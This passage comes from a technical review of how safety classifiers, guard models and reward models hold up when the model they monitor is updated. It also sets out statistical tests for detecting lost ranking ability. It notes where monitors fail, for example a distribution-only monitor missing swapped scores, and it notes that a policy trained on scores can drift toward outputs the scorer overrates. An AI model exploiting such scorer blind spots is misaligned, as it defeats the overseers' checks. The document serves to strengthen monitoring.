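Shire and Kim's first nine tests mostly compared base models with chat models, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine tests covered updates to chat models and steps in post-training, and the rate at least doubled or halved in only three. But chat models received raw prompts without their usual formatting in the first nine tests and formatted prompts in the other nine, so formatting could also explain the difference.

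Tsatsos also found that a fixed threshold can work worse on a successor model even when the probe's AUROC is similar. On a separate set of prompts, the AUROC of his probes changed by −0.015 to +0.042 after distillation. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### Why the AUROC results differ

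Duan's fixed probes lost more AUROC than Shire and Kim's. His median loss was 0.057 when he fine-tuned a quantized model. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it was about 0.04, while Shire and Kim found a loss of only about 0.009. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports average losses of 0.05 to 0.10 after LoRA. Shire and Kim compare their result with these losses and say they cannot explain the difference.

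Part of the explanation may be that Duan's probes used activations from the last token of each prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged them over all its tokens. When Shire and Kim used only the last token in their second group of tests, one probe's AUROC fell by 0.048, although they also chose the layer and regularisation again for that analysis.

*Represented but misread* (2026) offers indirect support from probes that detect who wrote a text. Probes that used the text's own tokens lost little accuracy between base and post-trained models. At the last position, even probes trained on the post-trained model often did worse than equivalent probes on the base model. Post-training may change the last position more because the model prepares its answer there. No one has tested this explanation for harm probes by varying only the position.

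### When outputs and labels change too

Updating the monitored model does not change whether a prompt is harmful, but it can change the model's responses and therefore their labels. In a check by Duan that covered only 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

The problem is clearest when the label describes the model's behaviour. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six language models. They used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to another's. On three tasks whose labels depended on the prompt, including unsafe-request detection, the best transferred probes kept at least 94% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model.

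They also built probes to predict sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Logistic probes trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.82, while transferred ones had 0.62. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the class averages, fell from 0.78 to 0.71 when transferred. This is partly because two models often react differently to the same prompt, so a transferred probe may correctly predict what the old model would have done but be wrong about the new one. Mapping the activations more accurately would not fix this, because the developer needs labels for the new model's behaviour.

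These were different models, not successive versions of one model, so an ordinary update might cause less disagreement. The same limitation applies to a test by Bakker and Louizos, which comes closer to monitoring real outputs. Six models answered the same prompts, and Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on the activations for one model's answers and applied them to another's. To make the activations comparable, they replaced each one with its angles to 600 shared examples.

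On prompts from one dataset, AUROC was 0.949 for probes trained and tested on the same model, and 0.864 for transferred probes. On another dataset, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. The transferred probes thus kept most of their ranking ability on another model's answers. But the activations and the answers changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Llama Guard 3 may also make different errors on different models' answers, which would change the measured AUROC even if the probes worked equally well.

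### Guard models that read text

In their early study of nine guard models, Liu and colleagues grouped answers to adversarial prompts by which of ten language models had written them, then calculated F1 and ECE for each group. The results varied widely, with Llama-Guard's F1 ranging from 44.4% to 74.6% and its ECE from 10.5% to 49.4%.

Llama-Guard had its lowest ECE on answers from Llama 2, the same group on which it had its lowest F1. This might look like good calibration with poor ranking, but a difference in the harm rate could produce both results. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and always has a confidence of 0.95 in its verdict. The table shows what happens when the harm rate falls:

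| Share of answers that are harmful | F1 | ECE of the confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.175 | 0.775 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.775 |

F1 falls with the harm rate, as in the earlier example. ECE also falls, because most answers are now harmless and the classifier is usually right about those. The classifier's ability to rank harmful answers above harmless ones has not changed.

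A low harm rate is a plausible explanation for the real result too, since eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers. A badly placed threshold could also lower F1 without reducing ranking ability. Liu and colleagues do not report AUROC, although they had the probabilities and labels to calculate it, since ECE requires both.

Another of their tests found the same reliance on the prompt that *SEA-SafeguardBench* reported. They replaced the answers to 200 prompts with a blank space and asked three versions of Llama-Guard to classify the answer. The newest version gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

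Comparisons of newer guard models often still rely on verdicts at one threshold. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a weighted F1 of 64.4% for Llama Guard 4 and 81.6% for its own guard on responses. Better ranking or a more suitable threshold could explain the difference. *TRACE* (2026) tests guard models on the reasoning and final answers of reasoning models, and scores the guards' verdicts with F1, precision, recall and error rates.

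*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares newer guard models, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, by F1 and AUPRC. Three of its test sets contain prompts with responses. AUPRC measures ranking, but it depends on the harm rate, which may differ between datasets. The datasets also don't represent successive versions of one monitored model.

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard model for Taiwanese usage, calculates AUPRC from the probability of the verdict's first token. The same probabilities could also be used to calculate AUROC.

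### The missing measurement

Tests on real models show that activation-based classifiers can still rank fixed prompts well after a substantial update to the monitored model, but their false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change by a large factor. Fine-tuning can also make the ranking worse, by an amount that varies between studies. The evidence for guard models that read text is weaker. Their F1 and ECE vary between policies, but these metrics do not show whether ranking ability also varies.

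None of these studies tests the same safety classifier on successive versions of one monitored model, with independent labels for each version's responses and measures of both ranking and calibration. They therefore do not show whether a real update can leave a classifier's mean harm score correct while its ranking fails.

Researchers could run the experiment on public checkpoints without training a new policy. Shire and Kim used models from several stages of post-training for OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, but scored only prompts. Researchers could give the model from each stage the same prompts, sample several responses per prompt, and score them all with one unchanged guard model. People who do not see the guard's scores or the model version would label the responses. Comparing within-prompt AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, ECE, and the gap between mean score and harm rate across stages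 would show whether ranking and calibration fail together.

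## How to test whether a scorer still ranks correctly

Nobody has published the full experiment, but a developer can run a smaller version as a routine test. The smaller version requires fresh outputs from the current policy, labels that do not depend on the scorer, and a sample large enough to tell a real loss of ranking ability from random variation.

### The procedure

Developers should run the test before deploying each new policy version. If the policy trains on the scores, they should also run it at several checkpoints during training.

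1. Draw prompts at random from those the policy receives in use. Generate several outputs to each prompt, from both the current policy and the previous version. If the scores will select the best of 16 outputs, generate 16.
2. Mix the two versions' outputs and ask people, or a judge unrelated to the scorer, to label them. Hide the scores and the version names.
3. For each version, compute the mean error (mean score minus mean label), ECE, pooled AUROC, within-prompt AUROC, and accuracy among the highest scores, for example the share of the top 5% that is really harmful.
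4. Score the anchor set again and compare the results with its old scores.
5. Calculate a margin of error for every change, and compare the labelled AUROC with the expected AUROC.
6. Choose a response using limits written down before the test.

The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model have no meaningful average, so the tester measures pairwise accuracy on responses to the same prompt instead of AUROC. The tester then compares this accuracy with the accuracy expected from the score gaps.

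Labellers who can see a score of 0.95 may look harder for harm, which would make the ranking appear better than it is. Mixing the two versions keeps drift in labellers' standards from looking like a change in the scorer, because labellers who become stricter do so for both versions equally.

If a scorer that reads only text scores the anchor set differently than before, by more than small numerical differences, someone has changed the model, its instructions or the software around it. This can easily happen when the scorer is another company's model. The anchor set cannot show how well any scorer ranks the new policy's outputs.

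Chance alone keeps ECE above zero, so a tester needs a baseline to compare it with. The tester can generate artificial labels from the scores, so that an output scored 0.3 has a 30% chance of being labeled harmful, and compute ECE on those labels. Nieboer and colleagues calculate expected AUROC in the same way for medical models and advise at least 100 rounds of artificial outcomes. The same simulation can therefore provide baselines for both ECE and AUROC.

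Sahoo and colleagues also call for labelled tests at every model update, which they describe as uncommon in production. They want developers to retrain the classifier every time as well. Results from real updates do not support that as a general rule, since many fixed probes ranked prompts almost as well after the update as before. Developers can test first to find out whether they need to retrain.

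### Finding enough harmful outputs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which works for quality grades. But if 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two harmful ones. Even a sample of 5,000 will contain only about 50, usually between 36 and 64.

Testers find harmful outputs faster if they label more of the high-scoring ones. Suppose a policy generates 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the tester can label only 3,000.

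| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or above | 2,000 | 600 | 500 | 150 | 4 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 8,000 | 240 | 500 | 15 | 16 |
| Below 0.10 | 90,000 | 160 | 2,000 | about 4 | 45 |

This plan yields about 169 harmful outputs, compared with about 30 in a random sample of 3,000. But the labelled sample isn't representative of the policy's outputs. Without correction, the harm rate appears to be 5.6% instead of 1%, and the classifier appears to catch 89% of harmful outputs at a threshold of 0.50, when it actually catches 60%.

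The tester corrects for this by weighting each output by the inverse of its chance of selection. The tester labelled one in four outputs in the top band, so each labelled output there counts four times. In the AUROC, each pair's weight is the product of its two outputs' weights. Landesberg and Narayan use the same kind of weights in their estimates when labelling favours some outputs over others. Unequal weights reduce precision, so the 169 harmful outputs provide about as much information as 74 equally weighted ones, which is still more than twice what random sampling provides.

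The test needs to include low-scoring outputs, because they contain the harm that the classifier misses. If the tester labels only 500 of them, there is a 41% chance of finding no harmful ones. Finding none would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.6% in that band, or 540 harmful outputs. With 2,000 labels, finding none would lower this limit to about 135.

Oversampling by the score mostly finds harmful outputs that the classifier already scores highly. A tester can also oversample outputs that users have reported or that a different classifier flags, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. To measure ranking within prompts, the tester should select whole prompts, for example by their highest output score, and label every output for each selected prompt.

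### How large a fall the sample can show

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, the typical size of its sampling error. With A as the AUROC, n₊ harmful outputs and n₋ harmless ones,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful outputs both score above a random harmless one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random harmful output scores above two random harmless ones. For planning, Hanley and McNeil use Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). These formulas assume exponentially distributed scores, but other distributions gave similar standard errors.

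Suppose the AUROC is 0.85 on 50 harmful and 200 harmless outputs. Then Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225, so

SE² = (0.1275 + 49 × 0.0166 + 199 × 0.0586) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00126

and the standard error is about 0.035. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.92.

After an update, the AUROC on a new sample of the same size is 0.78, with a standard error of 0.041. The standard error of the difference is √(0.035² + 0.041²) ≈ 0.054, so the fall of 0.07 is only 1.3 standard errors. If the true AUROC has fallen by that much, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect it only about 36% of the time, so finding no significant change would be weak evidence that ranking is intact. An 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs from each version, according to Hanley and McNeil's formula.

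Increasing the harmless outputs from 200 to 4,950, with the same 50 harmful ones, would lower the standard error of the first AUROC only from 0.035 to 0.034. Hanley and McNeil calculate a standard error of 0.036 for 60 outputs of each kind, so those 120 labels are about as precise as 250 labels with only 50 harmful outputs. At a harm rate of 1%, a tester who samples at random would need around 15,500 outputs per version to detect the fall in AUROC 80% of the time.

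*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* checked the formula against a more detailed calculation on 40 real data sets. The standard errors from the two methods agreed closely, except on two data sets that had only eight and sixteen positives.

### Paired tests and several outputs per prompt

The calculation above treats the two AUROCs as independent. If they come from the same cases, chance affects both in similar ways, so the estimate of their difference is more precise. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two AUROCs' variances minus twice their covariance. If the correlation between the AUROCs is 0.6, the standard error in the example falls from 0.054 to 0.034, and a 0.07 drop in AUROC becomes about two standard errors.

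DeLong's test is the usual way to compare paired AUROCs, meaning two AUROCs measured on the same examples. It estimates both variances and the covariance from the data, divides the difference between the AUROCs by its standard error, and treats the result as normally distributed (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*). It is suitable for comparing the current scorer with a retrained one on the same labelled outputs, or a probe's scores on the anchor set before and after an update. It is not suitable for comparing the outputs of two policy versions, because these are different texts with different labels.

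DeLong's test also assumes that the cases are independent, according to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, but eight outputs to one prompt are not. Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they test an animal several times, and *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* warns that the ordinary bootstrap can then give confidence intervals that contain the true AUROC too rarely. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* gives a similar warning about the Hanley–McNeil formula when one patient has several lesions.

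A tester can estimate the margin of error for a change in AUROC between two policy versions by bootstrapping by prompt. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps all of each prompt's outputs from both versions, and recalculates the change in AUROC. After about 2,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives the margin of error. Because both versions answered the same prompts, this method also accounts for any correlation between them. The ROC analysis package *pROC* uses 2,000 rounds by default but resamples individual observations, so a tester would have to change that step.

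If the tester also refits the map from scores to probabilities, each bootstrap round should include the refit. Landesberg and Narayan tried several methods on 1,000 outputs, 5% of which had reference labels. The 95% intervals that ignored uncertainty in the map contained the true average only 21% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping by prompt, with a refit in every round and a correction for bias, contained it 95% of the time.

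### The cost of repeated looks

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A developer who runs an independent test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) calculates a 98.4% chance for 81 independent tests. If the tests reuse some of the same data, the chance is lower but still far above 5%.

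Dividing the 5% among the year's tests would solve this, but each weekly test would then use a significance level of about 0.1%, and the chance of detecting the fall from 0.85 to 0.78 would drop from 36% to about 4%. A better option is to use a lenient limit for the weekly test and confirm any alarm on a larger set of newly labelled outputs. Reusing the labels that set off the alarm would carry the same chance error into the second test.

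Some statistical bounds remain valid however often a developer checks the results. In simulations of continuous monitoring, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that an ordinary bound's false alarm rate soon exceeded the allowed 10%, while a bound designed for continuous monitoring stayed within it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a monitor of this type for language models. Each batch of outputs has a few human labels and many automatic ones, and the monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average risk exceeds a fixed limit. The human labels correct the average error of the automatic ones, and better automatic labels lead to earlier alarms. The guarantee is approximate and requires enough human labels in every batch.

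Such monitors track averages, but AUROC is not a simple average over outputs. A tester can instead average over pairs, drawing one harmful and one harmless output at random from each prompt that has both. A pair counts as 1 if the scorer ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, ½ if it scores them equally and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates 1 minus the within-prompt AUROC, with every prompt weighted equally.

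### Errors in the reference labels

Random label errors make ranking look worse than it is. If a scorer orders 85% of pairs correctly and labellers pick the wrong output in 10% of pairs, independently of the scorer, the measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, or 78%. A tester who switches from perfect labels to these would see accuracy fall from 85% to 78% with no change in the scorer.

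When harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make the measured AUROC much too low. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and labellers find all of them but also mark 1% of harmless outputs as harmful. About half of the "harmful" labels are then wrong. If the true AUROC is 0.85, the measured AUROC is about 0.68, because the wrongly labelled outputs score no higher on average than other harmless ones. A second labeller should check every output labelled harmful, along with a random sample of the rest to find missed harm.

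Labels can also become noisier as a policy improves, since good answers are harder to tell apart. To check this, two people should independently label some outputs from each policy version. If they agree less often on the new version, part of the fall in measured ranking ability may come from the labels. Automatic judges can be inconsistent too. Landesberg and Narayan ran their reference judge with a setting that made its grades partly random, and they did not have it grade any answer twice to measure the effect.

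A judge that shares the scorer's errors makes the scorer look more accurate than it is. Suppose a scorer and a judge each order 80% of pairs correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of pairs. If they make the same errors, they agree on every pair, and the scorer appears perfect. This could happen if both models favour long answers or come from the same base model. Landesberg and Narayan advise against letting a model judge its own outputs without a check against outside labels. People should label a random sample of all pairs, because checking only the pairs on which the judge and scorer disagree would miss their shared mistakes.

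### Comparing labelled and expected AUROC

The expected AUROC helps show whether a fall in measured AUROC comes from the outputs or from the scorer. The tester fits a calibration map on the old policy's outputs, applies it to the scores of both the old and new policies' outputs, and compares the change in expected AUROC with the change in measured AUROC.

| Labelled AUROC | Expected AUROC | Most likely explanation |
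|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by about the same amount | The outputs have grown alike |
| Falls | Stays the same | The scorer puts more outputs in the wrong order |
| Stays the same | Rises | The scores are too far apart, or more varied outputs hide a weaker scorer |
| Stays the same | Falls | The scores are too close together, but their order is as good as before |

The brain-injury model from Nieboer and colleagues illustrates the first two rows. Its AUROC was 0.68 in the first of two later studies, where its own predictions implied 0.69, and 0.69 in the second, where they implied 0.74. It therefore did clearly worse than expected only in the second study. A permutation test that gave a single result for whether the patient groups differed rejected equality in both studies, so it could not separate the two causes.

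Neither explanation is certain. Both AUROCs also fall if the outputs differ as much as before but the scorer can no longer detect the differences and gives all the outputs similar scores. In the earlier example where only the spread of quality narrowed, expected accuracy fell much less than actual accuracy, although the scorer was as precise as before. If labellers still agree on which outputs are better, the differences are real and the scorer is missing them.

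The comparison also depends on the scale of the scores. Scorer A, which gave 0.80 to 20 outputs and 0.05 to the other 80, had an AUROC of 0.875. Doubling its logits would change these scores to 0.94 and 0.003 and raise the expected AUROC to 0.99, but the actual AUROC would still be 0.875. This gap comes from overconfidence, and recalibration would close it. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* reports that recalibrating a head-injury model for hospitals outside Europe reduced its expected AUROC from 0.83 to 0.78.

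A tester can compute the expected AUROC from thousands of unlabelled outputs, so its sampling error is small. The AUROC measured on labelled outputs is less precise. With 50 harmful and 200 harmless outputs, a gap of less than about 0.07 between the two AUROCs could easily be chance. If the scorer will be used in training or best-of-n, the tester should compare the two AUROCs on pairs of outputs from the same prompt.

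### What to do about the result

| Test result | Action |
|---|---|
| Ranking holds, but mean error or ECE rises | Recalibrate on fresh labels and reset any thresholds |
| Anchor scores change | Restore the old scorer or, for a probe, realign or retrain it |
| Only the labelled AUROC falls, and labellers still agree | Retrain on labelled outputs from the current policy |
| Both AUROCs fall, and labellers agree less often | Collect finer labels, or accept the lower ranking if the remaining differences are unimportant |
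| Within-prompt ranking is close to chance, or many bad outputs have top scores | Stop training on the score |
| Ranking fails only for one topic, language or use | Restrict the scorer to the uses where it still works |

Several of these results can occur together. If a policy is training on the scores, the run should stop before diagnosis begins, because each further training step may move the policy towards outputs that the scorer misjudges.

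Recalibration can reduce calibration error for one kind of output and increase it for another. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a map fitted on maths answers reduced the reward model's ECE on all four other kinds of task. The same procedure raised the comparison judge's ECE on all four, for example from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following tasks. A developer should therefore check the recalibrated probabilities separately for each main topic.

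The labels used for recalibration must also reflect the current harm rate or be weighted to match it. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on preference data with about 51% positives. When they fitted their map on a sample with 30% positives, it underestimated the average by 0.14. Counting outputs above a threshold and correcting for known error rates kept the average error below 0.007. But when the calibration and test samples matched, that method's confidence intervals were nine times as wide. The method is a useful fallback when the harm rate is changing and the classifier's error rates are stable.

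The developer should retrain the scorer on some of the fresh labels and keep the rest for testing. If the retrained scorer ranks the held-out outputs no better than before, the developer can ask people for finer labels, such as severity grades instead of "harmful or not", or direct comparisons of two good answers. If the scorer fails only at some tasks, it may be enough to stop using it for those. For example, a classifier that cannot rank different answers to one prompt may still find risky prompts for human reviewers.

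### Signals that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so developers may want to watch signals that don't need labels between tests. The simplest is the spread of scores among outputs for the same prompt. A sharp fall suggests that the outputs have become alike or that the scorer no longer distinguishes between them. A stable spread is weak evidence that ranking is intact, since Scorer B had the same set of scores as Scorer A but an AUROC of 0.50.

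If an update swaps the scores of harmful and harmless outputs but leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, a monitor that only compares the distributions before and after the update will miss it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests one such monitor, which compares recent scores from a safety classifier with scores from normal traffic. Both this monitor and the paper's own detected every simulated attack campaign. The paper's own monitor usually raised the alarm at a lower rate of attacks, but it also gave more false alarms on normal traffic. Attack campaigns change the mix of inputs and therefore the distribution of scores, so these results do not show that either monitor would detect a swap that leaves the distribution unchanged.

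Disagreement between scorers can reveal some misranking. If two reward models each order 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs. If their accuracy falls to 60%, disagreement rises to 48%. Anthropic's two reward models also disagreed more as training went on. But if a policy learns to produce outputs that both models score too highly, disagreement can fall while accuracy gets worse. Scorers with different training data and different base models are less likely to share such errors.

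Input drift is a change in the texts being scored, such as their length, topic or embeddings. Monitoring it gives false alarms when the new texts are easy to score, or when a change in the embeddings hardly affects the ranking, as with Tsatsos's probes. Monitoring only the prompts can also miss the problem. Landesberg and Narayan point out that a new policy can answer the same prompts in a style that the judge overrates.

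Mean confidence was also misleading in the simulated update by Sahoo and colleagues. These signals are most useful for deciding when to run an extra labelled test, and a lack of alarms is not a good reason to skip a scheduled one.

### What developers publish

Published results for reward models mostly cover ranking accuracy, which Shang and colleagues describe as the main measure and which the common benchmarks report. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows how much a benchmark figure can leave out. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, had an accuracy of 95.1% on the benchmark RM-Bench, but its AUROC for correctness on individual answers to a range of tasks was only 0.708. Its raw rewards averaged 0.90 after being passed through the logistic function, although 47% of the answers were correct. A Bradley–Terry model is not designed to produce probabilities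 of correctness, but a user who sees only the benchmark accuracy cannot know how far off these values are.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* notes that the technical reports for the language models DeepSeek-V4 (2026), Kimi K2 (2025) and Kimi K3 (2026) do not state whether the scores of the judges used in training are calibrated. The Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Kimi K3's judge ranks answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, so accuracy within a prompt is the more important figure. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy acts as the reward model, so a test against outside labels would be especially valuable. The paper also reviews eight earlier methods that use probabilities as training rewards. Two of them had calibrated scores, but none included a measurement of calibration on the policy's own outputs during training.

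Studies of guard models, such as *RealGuard*, often rely on F1, and Liu and colleagues report no AUROC. A more useful report would include AUROC within and across prompts, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, mean error and ECE. It would also state how many outputs were harmful and which policy generated the outputs, since the same scorer can perform very differently on another policy.

### Which alarm thresholds have evidence behind them

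The best-supported threshold for right-or-wrong rewards is a within-prompt AUROC of 0.5. The equation from Rad and colleagues predicts that training reverses direction at this value, and their experimental results matched. A scorer at 0.5 has already failed completely, so a developer would want an alarm well before then. No study has established how far above 0.5 to set the alarm.

Other common limits make results comparable, but the studies that used them did not derive them from the damage that a worse classifier causes. Duan counted losses of at least 0.05 in AUROC, Shire and Kim counted cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and both studies measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Regime-Conditional Verification* allowed each monitor a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.30, which would be far too high for some services. The 5% significance level is not based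 on damage either. It controls how often chance sets off an alarm, and with enough labels even a trivial change will be statistically significant.

A developer can instead set the alarm threshold by deciding how many more missed harmful outputs to accept. Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, 1% of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of those. If recall falls to 88%, it misses another 200 harmful outputs a day. If that is the most the developer will accept, the alarm has to detect a fall of two percentage points. Measuring a recall of 90% with a standard error of one point takes about 900 labeled harmful outputs, and reliably detecting a two-point change between versions takes more. A developer who can't collect that many has to accept an alarm that detects only larger falls, or add another safeguard behind the classifier.
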